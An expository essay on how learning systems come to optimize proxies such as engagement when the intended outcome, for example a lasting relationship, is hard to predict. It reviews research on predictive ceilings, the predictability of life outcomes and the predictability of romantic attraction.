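# What learning systems optimize when the intended outcome is largely unpredictable

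## Targets, proxies and the limits of prediction

An online matching service decides which profiles to show to which people. Suppose its members want lasting relationships and the company wants the same for them. The service records swipes (a yes or no to a profile), messages and occasional reports of dates from members. It finds out whether a couple is still together after three years only if they answer a questionnaire, and few do. The service has to choose profiles long before then. It uses a learning system, in which an algorithm fits the rule for choosing profiles to past data instead of a person writing the rule by hand. Such a system might come to optimize lasting relationships, or it might optimize something the service can observe sooner, such as the number of messages. An agency faces the same difficulty if it wants a child to be safe and well ten years from now but has only this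 year's case file.

The *target* is the outcome that the system exists to bring about, here a lasting relationship. A *proxy* is a measured quantity, such as messages per member, that stands in for the target in training, ranking or evaluation. Many common proxies measure *engagement*, which is how much people use a product, through clicks, time spent, messages or return visits. Proxies are a normal part of applied machine learning. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on decisions that people and algorithms make together, contrasts human judges with predictive models. In its account, the judges reason about things they cannot observe directly, such as future job performance, while the models are trained to predict whatever label the dataset already holds.

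A proxy does little harm as long as it ranks the options in the same order as the target would. Suppose introducing Ana to Ben would lead to about forty messages and a 5 percent chance of a lasting relationship, while introducing her to Carl would lead to fifteen messages and an 8 percent chance. A service that aims for lasting relationships but ranks matches by messages would pick Ben. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, call this kind of mismatch reward misspecification. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it as any case where the proxy fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference.

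An *optimizer* is any process that selects actions, models or designs by their score on a measure. The algorithm that trains the service's model is an optimizer, and so is a team of engineers who try two versions of the app and keep the one that produces more messages. The team's choices can make the product favor messages even if the model is trained only on marriages. The *ranking score* is the number the system uses to order its options. For the matching service, it might be the estimated chance that both people swipe yes, or a weighted sum of several such estimates.

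*Decision-time information* is everything the system can know when it has to act. Its limits are easy to overlook because prediction gets much easier once events are under way. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, separate forecasts made beforehand from "peeking", in which the forecaster watches the early part of a process and extrapolates. A film's opening weekend predicts its total revenue well, but it comes too late to help decide which film to make. Likewise, two people who have exchanged two hundred messages are more likely to be a good match than two strangers, but the service had to decide whether to introduce them before they had exchanged any.

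### How far prediction can go

The usual measure of predictive success is R², the share of an outcome's variance that predictions account for on new cases. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the predictions) / (variance of the outcome).

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, tried to forecast 484 life outcomes and found that most were not very predictable. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The researchers explain that scores can fall below 0 when a model is tested on people outside its training sample.

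How high could the score go? Write Y for the outcome and X for the decision-time information. Many cases will share the same X, and no method that uses only X can tell them apart, so it has to make the same prediction for all of them. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their average outcome, E[Y|X]. The *predictive ceiling* is the R² of a forecaster who knows all these averages exactly:

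ceiling = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y).

Martin and colleagues express the same quantity as 1 minus the share of variance that remains among cases that look alike. The two forms are equal because total variance is the variance between groups of such cases plus the average variance within them.

*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) divides prediction error into irreducible error and learning error. Irreducible error is the variation among cases that share the same X. Learning error is the gap between a method's estimated averages and the true ones.

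A small example shows both irreducible error and learning error. Suppose the matching service knows only whether the two people in each pair live near each other, and half of all pairs do. Of the nearby pairs, 30 percent last a year, and of the distant pairs, 10 percent do. Overall, 20 percent last, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A forecaster who knows both percentages still has an average squared error of 0.15, which is irreducible because pairs that look identical to the service have different outcomes. Knowing the percentages reduces the error by only 0.01, so R² can be at most 0.01/0.16, or about 0.06. If the service instead learns from a small sample in which, by chance, 40 percent of nearby pairs lasted, its wrong estimate adds a learning error of 0.005 and cuts R² to about 0.03. More data of the same kind would bring the estimate back to 30 percent and R² back to 0.06, but no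 higher.

To raise the ceiling, the service has to learn something new about each pair. Suppose it asks whether both people want children, and the answer splits the nearby pairs into two equal groups, one in which 50 percent of pairs last and one in which 10 percent do. The ceiling then triples to about 0.19. But Lundberg and colleagues stress that new questions multiply the groups whose averages the method has to estimate. Twenty yes-or-no questions divide couples into more than a million groups, most of them nearly empty in any realistic sample. Each question lowers irreducible error but may raise learning error, so accuracy can improve or worsen.

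A limit on predictive accuracy therefore always depends on the information available. The claim that relationships are unpredictable is incomplete unless it specifies what information the prediction uses and how far ahead it looks. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) object to the word "irreducible" on these grounds. Error that no method can remove with today's survey answers may disappear with better measurements, and they argue that nobody can know how much of what remains is pure chance. They are right about the word, but the concept still applies because a system can use only the information it has when it acts. Some of what decides a couple's future, such as a job offer in another city next spring, does not yet exist when the service introduces them. Other factors do exist, but the service never asked about them or asked too coarsely, so that "wants children"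 describes both people who long for children and people who would mildly agree to have them.

A model's R² on new cases is evidence of a lower bound on the ceiling, but it cannot show how high the ceiling is, because a poor score may come from learning error alone. Even when the ceiling is low, differences between groups can matter a good deal. In the example, nearby pairs last three times as often as distant ones, yet distance explains only 6 percent of the variance. Averages can also be accurate when individual forecasts are not. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier model of how far posts spread on Twitter that explained about a third of the variance in individual cases, although average predicted and actual sizes matched almost perfectly.

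### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A matching service needs to identify which action makes a good relationship more likely. This can be a very different problem from forecasting relationships, which the service does not need to do for its own sake.

Suppose the service offers coaching to a random half of its 10,000 members, and 12 percent of members with coaching find a lasting relationship, compared with 10 percent of those without it. The 5,000 coached members form 600 lasting relationships instead of the 500 they would have formed without coaching. Most people would call that 20 percent increase a success, but knowing who received coaching barely helps predict who will find a lasting relationship. The overall success rate is 11 percent, so the variance in outcomes is 0.11 × 0.89, or about 0.098. The two group averages are each one percentage point from the overall rate, so the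 variance between groups is 0.01², or 0.0001. Coaching therefore explains about 0.0001 / 0.098, or 0.1 percent, of the variance.

The figures are invented, but medicine has a similar case. Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, discuss the finding that aspirin correlates only 0.034 with the prevention of heart attacks, which is again about 0.1 percent of variance. Yet the risk fell from 1.71 to 0.93 percent, a cut of 46 percent. They also warn that an effect measured early may grow, hold steady or fade, and that only long-term measurement can show which. This matters for any target that lies years away. Interventions usually explain only a small share of the variance in outcomes. According to *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (2026), treatment effects are almost always small compared with the differences between the people treated,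 which is why experimenters often record each person's outcome before the intervention and subtract it.

An excellent forecast can also be useless for choosing what to do. Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, take the case of a college that wants its first-year students to return. Midterm grades forecast who will return because they reflect many causes at once, including outside work, weak preparation and family background. A diagnostic calculus test forecasts less well but shows who needs tutoring. In their simplest model, a student returns only if two conditions hold, such as enough free time and enough calculus, and each can fail independently. Suppose each fails a quarter of the time, and repairing one costs half of what a returning student is worth. An official who knew with certainty which students were going to leave should then do nothing,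 because repairing the same condition for all of them would rescue only three in seven, too few to cover the cost. An official who knew only which students had the time but lacked the calculus could tutor those students and gain more than the tutoring costs.

Liu and colleagues prove more generally that when an outcome depends on yes-or-no conditions, predicting it never yields the best policy unless a single action is decisive. Their proof assumes that the planner already knows how the conditions produce the outcome, which no matching service does, but the distinction between predicting an outcome and choosing the best action still applies. If Ana has a 30 percent chance of a lasting relationship with anyone she meets and Dan has a 5 percent chance, a model that predicts this correctly will have a respectable R² but give the service no reason to show either of them one profile before another.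 Ranking depends on how much one person's chances differ between the options open to them.

A system may therefore still be able to optimize an outcome that is hard to predict. The fact that nobody can predict which couples will last does not show that the service must be optimizing something else. The coaching in the example improves the target even though nobody can say which members it helped. An experiment with roughly 3,800 people in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but the experimenters would have to wait to see whether the relationships last.

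### Three meanings of drift

People who worry that systems "drift to proxies" may mean any of three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

One claim is that the learner drifts from its target even when engineers train it on that target directly. When the target is mostly unpredictable, the trained model ends up ranking its options by something predictable instead, such as who tends to get replies. Researchers can test this claim about algorithms with mathematics and controlled experiments.

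A system's builders can also choose the proxy themselves. The algorithm then does exactly what its objective specifies, because the substitution was made earlier, during design. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually open example from Pinterest, an image-sharing service. The paper's ideal objective rewards recommendations after which the user comes back and stays active. Return visits are sparse, delayed and hard to credit to any one recommendation, so the researchers wrote a second objective that instead rewards saves and deeper exploration within the session, which they chose because such behavior predicts later return. Even the ideal objective is itself a proxy if the intended outcome is that people are better off, since it measures only whether they keep using the service.

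The remaining claim is that the system changes people. A service that rewards quick replies might, over months, lead its members to value quick replies, or make their behavior more uniform and so easier to predict. The proxy would then appear to become a better predictor because users had changed to fit it. Testing this requires data on the same people over time and a comparison group that used a different version of the system or none at all. A memo that sets message counts as the company's goal would be good evidence about the builders but not about the other two claims.

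In AI alignment, the best-known earlier account of these worries is Paul Christiano's post *What failure looks like* (2019). Its first part concerns goals that are easy to measure over short periods. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many methods of persuasion and keep what works. Trial and error does not work for someone who wants to help Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick signal shows success. Christiano's other examples include the contrast between reported life satisfaction and a life that is actually good. He argues that easily measured goals already have the advantage, and that machine learning widens it by searching through far more strategies than people could try. He expects society to set up proxies for what it cares about and, for a while, to repair them as they fail. Eventually, he predicts, pursuing the proxies will no longer serve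 the real goals, and the repairs will also be chosen by trial and error on something measurable.

Christiano's argument mostly extends the claim about builders to a whole economy, and its predictions of manipulation draw partly on the claim about changing people. It offers illustrations but no data. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke (2020) found little in it about how likely the world would be to get stuck in such a state or how bad that state would be. In a comment on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman doubted that the state would last, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo things like click-maximizing feeds.

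Christiano's distinction also differs from the predictive ceiling. He sorts goals by how easily and quickly someone can measure success, while the ceiling concerns what a system can foresee before it acts. Whether a relationship will last is hard to foresee but fairly easy to measure with a questionnaire three years later, so trial and error can work, though slowly. Whether someone has a good life may be impossible to measure, however long anyone waits.

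## How well life outcomes can be predicted

Nobody knows the true averages that set the limit on how accurately a child's school grades can be predicted. Researchers can only approach that limit from below, by giving many people the same data and measuring how accurate the best predictions are. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe the best-known attempt, a contest they ran in 2017 called the Fragile Families Challenge.

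The contest drew on a survey that follows several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned parents, teachers and eventually the children, tested the children, and visited their homes. Contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. They had to predict six things about the same families when the child was 15: the child's grade point average, the child's grit (a questionnaire measure of perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it had faced, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. The organizers released the answers for half the families as training data and kept most of the rest secret until the contest ended.

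Valid entries came from 160 teams. The best R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a philosophical study of what can be proved from such contests, gives the top scores as 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. For comparison, the organizers fitted an ordinary regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education when the child was born, and the outcome (or something close to it) at age nine. The winners did only slightly better than this regression, and many entries did worse.

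Salganik and colleagues also report that even the two most dissimilar entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, so averaging the entries brought little improvement. Every team made its large errors on the same families, such as those whose child had unusually high or low grades and those that had in fact been evicted.

### Hundreds of outcomes from one survey

Six outcomes are a small sample, and the organizers might have picked ones that are hard to predict. In 2026, Cantrell and colleagues used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, including honors classes, eating breakfast, asthma, and household income. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, combining 17 types of model with different settings and ways of selecting variables. They chose the best model using one set of cases and tested it on another, because testing it on the cases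 used to choose it would make it look better than it is.

The median R² was 0.03. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the winning model did no better than guessing the average. The automated procedure does not seem to explain these low scores, since its scores were close to those of the Challenge winners on all five outcomes that both studies covered.

The researchers also measured *skill*, which is how much a complex model gains over a very simple one. The term comes from weather forecasting, where a good forecast has to beat simple rules such as assuming that tomorrow will be like today. Their simple model used only the one variable that correlated best with the outcome. Median skill was 0.01. Even in the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, median skill was only 0.06. The most predictable outcomes included these:

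| Outcome at age 15 | R² from one variable | R² of winning model |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Height | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Body mass index | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Weight | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Most of these change slowly. For height, the single best variable was the child's sex, and a model with only sex and height percentile at age nine matched the 0.62 that complex modeling reached. Where the models predicted well, they mostly predicted that things would stay as they were. Outcomes that concerned only the parents were also easier to predict than outcomes that concerned only the teenager, with medians of 0.11 and 0.02. The difference remained when the researchers looked separately at outcomes that earlier interviews had covered and outcomes that they had not.

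Composite scales, which combine answers to several questions, had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this, because chance influences on single answers tend to cancel out in a sum. Suppose, for example, that a fifth of the variance in each answer reflects a lasting condition, such as poverty, and the rest is noise peculiar to that answer. If the available data explain 10 percent of the variance in the lasting condition, the R² for a single answer is 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. Averaging six such answers cuts the noise variance to a sixth, so the lasting condition makes up 60 percent of the variance and R² rises to 0.06. R² rises because the averaged outcome contains less noise, even though the families' lives are no more predictable than before. Still, many single items were easier to predict than the typical scale.

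### Why the predictions failed

To find out where the errors came from, Lundberg and colleagues held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families. They focused on grades and chose many children who had done much better or worse than the winning model predicted. The person leading each interview did not know how the child's grades compared with the prediction.

Some causes arose after the interviews at age nine, so the data could not include them. Bella had a happy childhood with married, employed parents, but then her father died, and she later dropped out of high school. Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. During the term that the survey asked about, he worked in the basement and played video games. He reported a grade average of 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother stopped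 him from working downstairs.

Other causes were already present, but the survey missed them. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbor looked after Lola before school, and her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that got her into a better school. She averaged 3.75 against a prediction of 3.04. Hennessey told interviewers at nine that she felt "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police, but the model could not distinguish her from a child who was merely a little distant from her mother. She averaged 1.25 against a prediction of 2.71.

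The interviews did not turn up a short list of missing questions that would have corrected many cases, which makes it less likely that the survey's designers had overlooked something obvious. However, people explain their lives with hindsight, and a parent's death does not affect every child's grades in the same way. The interviews show how prediction errors can arise, but they cannot show how much of the total error comes from later events and how much from poor measurement. In a review of this field, *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course*, Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues (2026) also name unexpected events as a likely cause of error.

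### Predicting births in the Netherlands

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger test, with far more people and an outcome that is easy to record. In this contest, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data from 2020 and earlier. One part of the contest used a survey on health, values, relationships and plans for children, with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The other used government registers of income, work, education, housing and family ties for the whole population, which gave the teams about 4 million people to train on.

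The organizers scored the models by F1, a measure suited to outcomes that happen to a minority. It combines *precision*, the share of predicted births that really happened, with *recall*, the share of actual births that the model predicted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Out of every 1,000 people in the survey, about 220 had a child. The best model would predict a child for about 160 people, and about 145 of those predictions would be correct. This gives a precision of 91 percent, a recall of 66 percent and an F1 of 0.76. In the registers, about 150 people in 1,000 had a child. The best model there would predict a child for about 175 people, and about 96 of those predictions would be correct, for a precision of 55 percent, a recall of 64 percent and an F1 of 0.59.

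F1 and R² are not on the same scale, but squaring the correlation between the yes-or-no predictions and the actual births gives a rough conversion. The result is about 0.5 for the survey and about 0.26 for the registers. The survey figure is imprecise because the final test covered only 395 people. Still, births over the next three years were much more predictable than most of what Cantrell and colleagues tried to forecast six years ahead, although both papers describe their outcomes as hard to predict.

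Much of the survey's success comes from asking people whether and when they intend to have a child. A simple model that used only those answers reached an F1 of 0.64, and only 38 percent of the entries beat it. When the organizers removed the answers about intentions from two strong models, accuracy fell substantially. The registers contain no comparable information. Part of the survey's lead came from its higher share of births. After the organizers corrected for this, the survey model, trained on about 1,000 people, still scored between 0.63 and 0.68, at least as well as the model trained on the records of 4 million.

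Sivak and colleagues also note that the best models scored three times as high as a simple demographic model based on facts such as age, education and existing children. That comparison makes the best models look better than they are. The demographic model scored 0.19 on the registers, while predicting that everyone would have a child would have scored 0.26. The demographic model scored so low because it predicted a birth only when the estimated chance was above 50 percent, which is rare when only 15 percent of people have a child. The intentions model used the same cutoff, so a better one might have raised its score too and left even less for complex models to add.

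Decision-tree ensembles, a well-established technique, came first in both parts of the contest. Among newer methods, a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) trained on sequences of life events and a large language model adapted to life histories written out as text both scored 0.57 on the registers. The register model improved little with data on more than about 100,000 people, and the survey model with data on more than about 1,000. The five best register models all missed the same 21 percent of people who had a child. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model, however, raised the score from 0.63 to 0.68 among the people for whom both were available.

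Flat learning curves are good evidence that a larger sample would not much improve a given method's predictions. They are weaker evidence of a low ceiling on predictive accuracy, since a method can level off because it is unable to use information the data contain. The evidence for a low ceiling is stronger when very different methods level off at about the same score and fail on the same people, as happened with the registers.

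### How much of a birth is chance

Sivak and colleagues used medical research on conception to estimate part of the role of chance. They simulated a population in which only age, having a partner, wanting a child and luck affect whether someone has a child. Everyone who has a partner and wants a child starts trying at once and never stops. Their chance of conceiving each month depends on their age and on a randomly drawn level of fertility. Some pregnancies end in loss, and some births result from failed contraception. A model given each person's age, partnership status and intentions can then make errors only because of these random events.

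In this idealized population, assuming that 1 percent of births result from failed contraception, a model reached an F1 of 0.94 for a group like the survey's and 0.96 for one like the registers'. The scores were 0.86 and 0.88 under the assumption of 17 percent, which is the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned.

Better models probably could not close all of the gap between 0.76 and 0.86 or 0.94. Real people separate, postpone and change their minds, often for reasons that did not exist in 2020, so the highest achievable score on the survey data is probably lower than in the simulation. On the other hand, the simulation treats differences in fertility as luck, and genetic or health data might explain some of them. The researchers acknowledge both points and conclude that chance in conception and pregnancy limits prediction but cannot by itself explain why the models fell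 so far short of perfection.

### Do low scores mean that lives are unpredictable?

In a shorter account of the same contest, *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, Sivak and Stulp (2026) go further and suggest that the modest accuracy "may reflect the inherent unpredictability of life outcomes". Many readers drew the same conclusion from the Fragile Families Challenge.

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, that conclusion follows only if two conditions hold. First, the models must be varied enough, and the training data large enough, for the best entry to come close to the best possible use of the variables. Second, the low scores must not result from missing variables or a poor measure of the outcome. The Challenge partly meets the first condition, because 160 teams tried most of the methods available at the time, but they had only 2,121 families to learn from.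 Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and allowed them to interact only in pairs, a model would have 500,500 quantities to estimate. Some of the shortfall may therefore be learning error that all the teams shared. The Dutch contest suggests how large this error could be. When the organizers trained the best register model on a sample as small as the survey's, its F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.50.

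The cases of Lola and Hennessey show that the second condition clearly fails. Freiesleben and Zezulka also doubt that results for 15-year-olds from mostly disadvantaged city families apply to everyone. They cite a study of Americans in their forties in which hourly wages were predictable with an R² of 0.53, although total income and employment were not.

Yan and Rahal raise a more radical objection to the word "irreducible". If nobody can tell how much of the remaining error is due to chance, no result, however bad, could show that researchers had reached the limit of prediction. They add that this limit depends on the question. Predicting whether someone will ever have a child is a different problem from predicting when, and the next election is easier to predict than the third from now.

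This is a sound objection to the word "inherent", but it does not show that prediction will improve. Yan and Rahal write that life trajectories may one day be "trivial to predict", but by their own argument nobody can know that either, and any failure could be blamed on data that nobody has collected yet. Their claim that chance cannot be measured also needs qualifying, because researchers can estimate part of the chance in births from biology. Eliminating that part of the uncertainty would take information about individual cells and monthly cycles, which no institution is likely to have.

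### Where prediction has done better

The best-known positive result comes from Denmark. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) present *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* as a challenge to pessimism about predicting life outcomes. They trained a transformer, life2vec, on day-by-day records of health, work, income and residence for the country's six million inhabitants. The model estimated which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years. It scored 0.41 on a measure where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, 11 percent better than the other methods they tried.

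That is real progress on a hard task, but still far from accurate prediction for individuals. The measure is a form of correlation, and its square is about 0.17, close to the best result for grades in the Challenge. The model also worked better for people with more health records, many of whom were presumably already ill. The transformer that performed worse than decision trees in the Dutch contest was adapted from life2vec.

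*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on the medical histories of about 400,000 British volunteers that estimates the risk of more than 1,000 diseases. Given two people of the same sex and similar age, only one of whom later receives a certain diagnosis, the model gives that person the higher risk about 76 percent of the time, or 70 percent when the diagnosis is ten years away. This could help a health service decide whom to screen. But when the model generated people's future diagnoses from age 60, only 17 percent of those for the first year were correct, compared with 12 to 13 percent using age and sex alone. The model was also worse at predicting diabetes than a single blood test.

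How well death can be predicted depends heavily on the question. Delphi-2M is very good at recognizing when death will be the next event in a medical record, because serious illness usually comes first. In *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, Breen and Seltzer tried something much harder, predicting the age at death of 121,000 American men born in 1910 from what the census recorded about them at 29 or 30. The best combination of seven algorithms explained 1.3 percent of the variance. At age 65, men with a college education could expect to live nearly three years longer than men with only elementary schooling, but in both groups some died in their late sixties and others lived past 95. Breen and Seltzer warn that many studies of mortality look more successful because they mix people of different ages, and age then accounts for most of the predictive accuracy. The Max Planck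 Institute for Demographic Research (2026) also reports that machine learning did not significantly improve on classical methods of predicting individual mortality among older Americans.

The newest positive result comes from *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which adapted a language model with 24 billion parameters to the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. Given each history up to a random point, the model predicted the type of the next event correctly in 61.6 percent of cases, compared with 58.2 percent for decision trees. It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly in 35.3 percent of cases, compared with 15.0 percent for decision trees.

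Most of the gain is thus in timing. The task is also made easier because many events follow from earlier ones by rule. For example, people who begin military service nearly always finish it. The model receives no information about when the next event will happen, but the task guarantees that there is one. Its predictions of when a particular future event would happen were off by more than four years on average. The results are a clear improvement over earlier models of the same data, but they do not overturn the low scores for outcomes such as grades and hardship, which the model was not used to predict.

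Tabular foundation models are the most important untested alternative. These are neural networks, such as TabPFN, that have been trained on many prediction problems before they are applied to a new table of data. Cantrell and colleagues did not include them and call their likely performance an open question. They might predict better, because prior training should help most when a sample is small and learning error is large, as in the Fragile Families data. But they cannot predict events such as the death of a child's father four years later.

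Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that, with the data institutions usually have, predictions of individual life outcomes will often beat chance but will mostly be poor, especially for young and disadvantaged people, and that simple models will often do nearly as well as complex ones. The studies of 2026 support this conclusion, but the evidence does not establish the broader claims that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable or that modern AI has made them predictable. It is not known how much of the remaining error better data could remove, and the amount surely differs from one outcome to another.

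The narrower conclusion matters more to an agency that has only this year's case file, because it cannot act on variables that nobody has recorded. The exceptions, where prediction worked best, were outcomes that change slowly, are near in time, are already under way or are things people have said they intend to do. An agency that wants accurate predictions will find them most easily among these outcomes, whether or not they are the ones it cares about.

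## How well relationships can be predicted

Researchers have used machine learning to predict relationships before two people meet, after a first date, while one is getting interested in the other, in established couples, and before a break-up. Most used random forests, which average thousands of decision trees and can find combinations of variables that nobody specified.

### Before two people meet

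Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, tested whether questionnaires can predict who will be attracted to whom. They ran speed-dating events for single students, 163 in 2005 and 187 in 2007. A week or two beforehand, the students answered a half-hour questionnaire on more than 100 traits and preferences, including personality, values, self-rated attractiveness and the qualities they wanted in a partner. Each student then had about twelve four-minute dates with students of the opposite sex and rated their desire for each person on a nine-point scale.

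A rating like this depends on the rater, the person rated, and the particular pair. Suppose the average rating at an event is 5. Ana gives her dates an average of 6, so she is one point more easily attracted than average. Ben receives an average of 5.5, so he is half a point more popular than average. If Ana gives Ben an 8, the event average and these two differences account for 6.5 points, and the other 1.5 are specific to how Ana sees Ben. Psychologists call the variation in these three quantities actor, partner and relationship variance. Partner variance is the *popularity component* of attraction, the part shared by everyone who meets a person. Relationship variance is the *compatibility component*, the part specific to one pair.

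Actor variance does not help a matching service rank profiles for Ana. Popularity helps it rank Ben and Carl, but their order is the same for every woman at the event. Only compatibility could justify giving each member a different list.

| Component | Share of all variation in desire | Share of the component that models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | 12–14% | 4–18% |
| Partner (popularity) | 23–26% | 7–27% |
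| Relationship (compatibility) | 31–36% | none |
| Measurement error | 27–32% | |

Compatibility was the largest component, and the models could not predict it. Their scores ranged from −4.6 to 1.3 percent, where a negative score means the model did worse than guessing the average for every pair. Students' ratings of their own attractiveness helped predict their popularity, and how choosy they expected to be helped predict how readily they desired others.

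The low ends of the ranges match the hardest test, in which Joel and colleagues trained models on the 2005 students and used them to predict the 2007 students' ratings. The correlations were 0.19 for actor variance and 0.26 for partner variance, which square to about 4 and 7 percent. The higher figures are probably too high, because the researchers had chosen the variables using the same students' data. Allowing for the size of each component, the questionnaires accounted for roughly 2 to 8 percent of all the variation in desire. A matching algorithm trained on such data would learn to predict some differences in popularity, but nothing specific to a pair.

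The researchers also tested whether random forests could detect compatibility if it existed. They simulated speed dates in which desire depended on how one person's traits fitted the other's preferences, and the method detected this. The result makes a faulty method unlikely, but it does not rule out learning error, because the models had only about 1,000 real dates from which to learn how up to 362 variables combine. Joel and colleagues acknowledge that compatibility might consist of many tiny effects, which would take many thousands of participants to detect.

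The students were also nearly all about 20 and at university, so age and education could hardly affect who suited whom. A dating service open to everyone can safely assume that most 20-year-olds would rather date someone of 20 than someone of 40. Differences between partners may also matter later in a relationship. *Sleeping with the enemy* (Arpino and Di Nallo, 2025) cites earlier research in which couples who differed in ethnicity or education were more likely to separate. The score of zero therefore applies only to compatibility among people who are already similar in age and education.

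Shang, Yan and Liu (2025), in *Love First, Know Later*, had a language model play both people on a simulated date and then rate how well they suited each other. They tested the ratings against real speed dates using AUC. This is the chance that a pair who matched gets a higher rating than a pair who did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The simulated dates scored 0.60, and an ordinary regression on the same information about each pair scored 0.61.

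Shang and colleagues also prove that their method approaches the best possible matching as the simulated people become perfect imitations of the real ones. But perfect imitation requires knowledge of each person that a profile lacks. The proof also assumes that a few critical moments decide a relationship and that people respond to such moments consistently. In a second test, on divorce, the simulation scored 0.92, but regression scored 1.00 on the same questionnaire. This suggests that the answers already reflected the state of the marriage, so the test is weak evidence about forecasting.

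### After the first date

Compatibility is easier to predict once two people have talked, even for four minutes. When Joel and colleagues gave their models the students' impressions of each date, the models predicted 16 to 29 percent of the compatibility component. The best predictor was a feeling of chemistry. But the students reported chemistry and desire on the same form, so the models were partly predicting a feeling from another description of the same feeling.

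Later behavior is better evidence that compatibility is real. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* (Baxter, Maxwell and colleagues, 2022) combined three speed-dating studies with follow-up questions over the following days and weeks. The 559 participants, who included people from outside universities and a group of men who date men, went on more than 6,600 dates. The researchers calculated how much each person had liked a date beyond what the person's own choosiness and the date's popularity would explain, then checked whether this unique liking predicted what happened next.

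With each step up in unique liking, the odds of getting in touch rose by 56 percent, the odds of meeting up or corresponding by 43 percent, and the odds of still being interested later by 75 percent. Popularity was a stronger predictor of getting in touch and of later interest, but a weaker predictor of meeting up or corresponding, raising those odds by only 15 percent. These are early steps, and few of them will have led to a lasting relationship.

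People who only observe a date can tell much less. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, the transcripts of 964 dates from the 2007 events. They asked it how likely each pair was to exchange contact details, which 23 percent of pairs did. Its answers had a correlation of 0.12 with the outcomes, explaining about 1.4 percent of the variance. The correlation was 0.13 for people who read the transcripts and 0.31, or nearly 10 percent of the variance, for people who watched the videos.

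GPT-4 and the human readers both took a positive tone as a good sign, although it was almost unrelated to matching. Both also overlooked talk about money, one of the strongest signs that a pair would not match. Still, GPT-4's ratings slightly improved predictions based on the daters' own stated intentions.

Even the video result may have little to do with compatibility. Two popular people are more likely to say yes to each other, so observers could do fairly well by noticing who was good-looking. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, but a newer model reading the same transcripts would still miss faces and voices. A current model that watched the videos would be a fairer test, especially if researchers scored it on compatibility alone.

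### While interest grows or fades

Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development*, studied the period between a first meeting and a relationship by following 208 single first-year students through ten surveys over seven months. Together, the students named 1,065 people they had met at university and might want a relationship with, and they kept rating their interest in each from 1 to 7. Average interest fell by nearly a point within three weeks. Only 112 of the 1,065 became dating partners.

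The researchers had 159 measures of each student and 30 judgments the student made about each potential partner, such as how exciting the person was and whether the interest seemed mutual. The judgments explained about 35 percent of the variance in initial interest, while the measures of the student explained about 11 percent. In a stricter test, the researchers chose the variables using four-fifths of the data and tested the models on the rest. The judgments still explained about 30 percent, but the measures of the student explained almost nothing.

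Forecasts of later interest were much worse. No model explained more than 10 percent of the variance in a student's final rating of a person, or more than 2.4 percent of the variance in how interest changed. A student's first judgments reflected their interest at the time fairly well but did little to predict which attractions would last.

Many dating services ask members what they want in a partner. Eastwick and colleagues tested whether such preferences matter by checking, for 14 traits including attractive, dependable and optimistic, whether each trait raised interest more among students who had said beforehand that they wanted it. None of the 14 effects was significant, and they averaged only 0.02 points on a seven-point scale of interest. Students were more interested in people they found attractive, by about half a point per standard deviation, whether or not they had said attractiveness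 was important to them.

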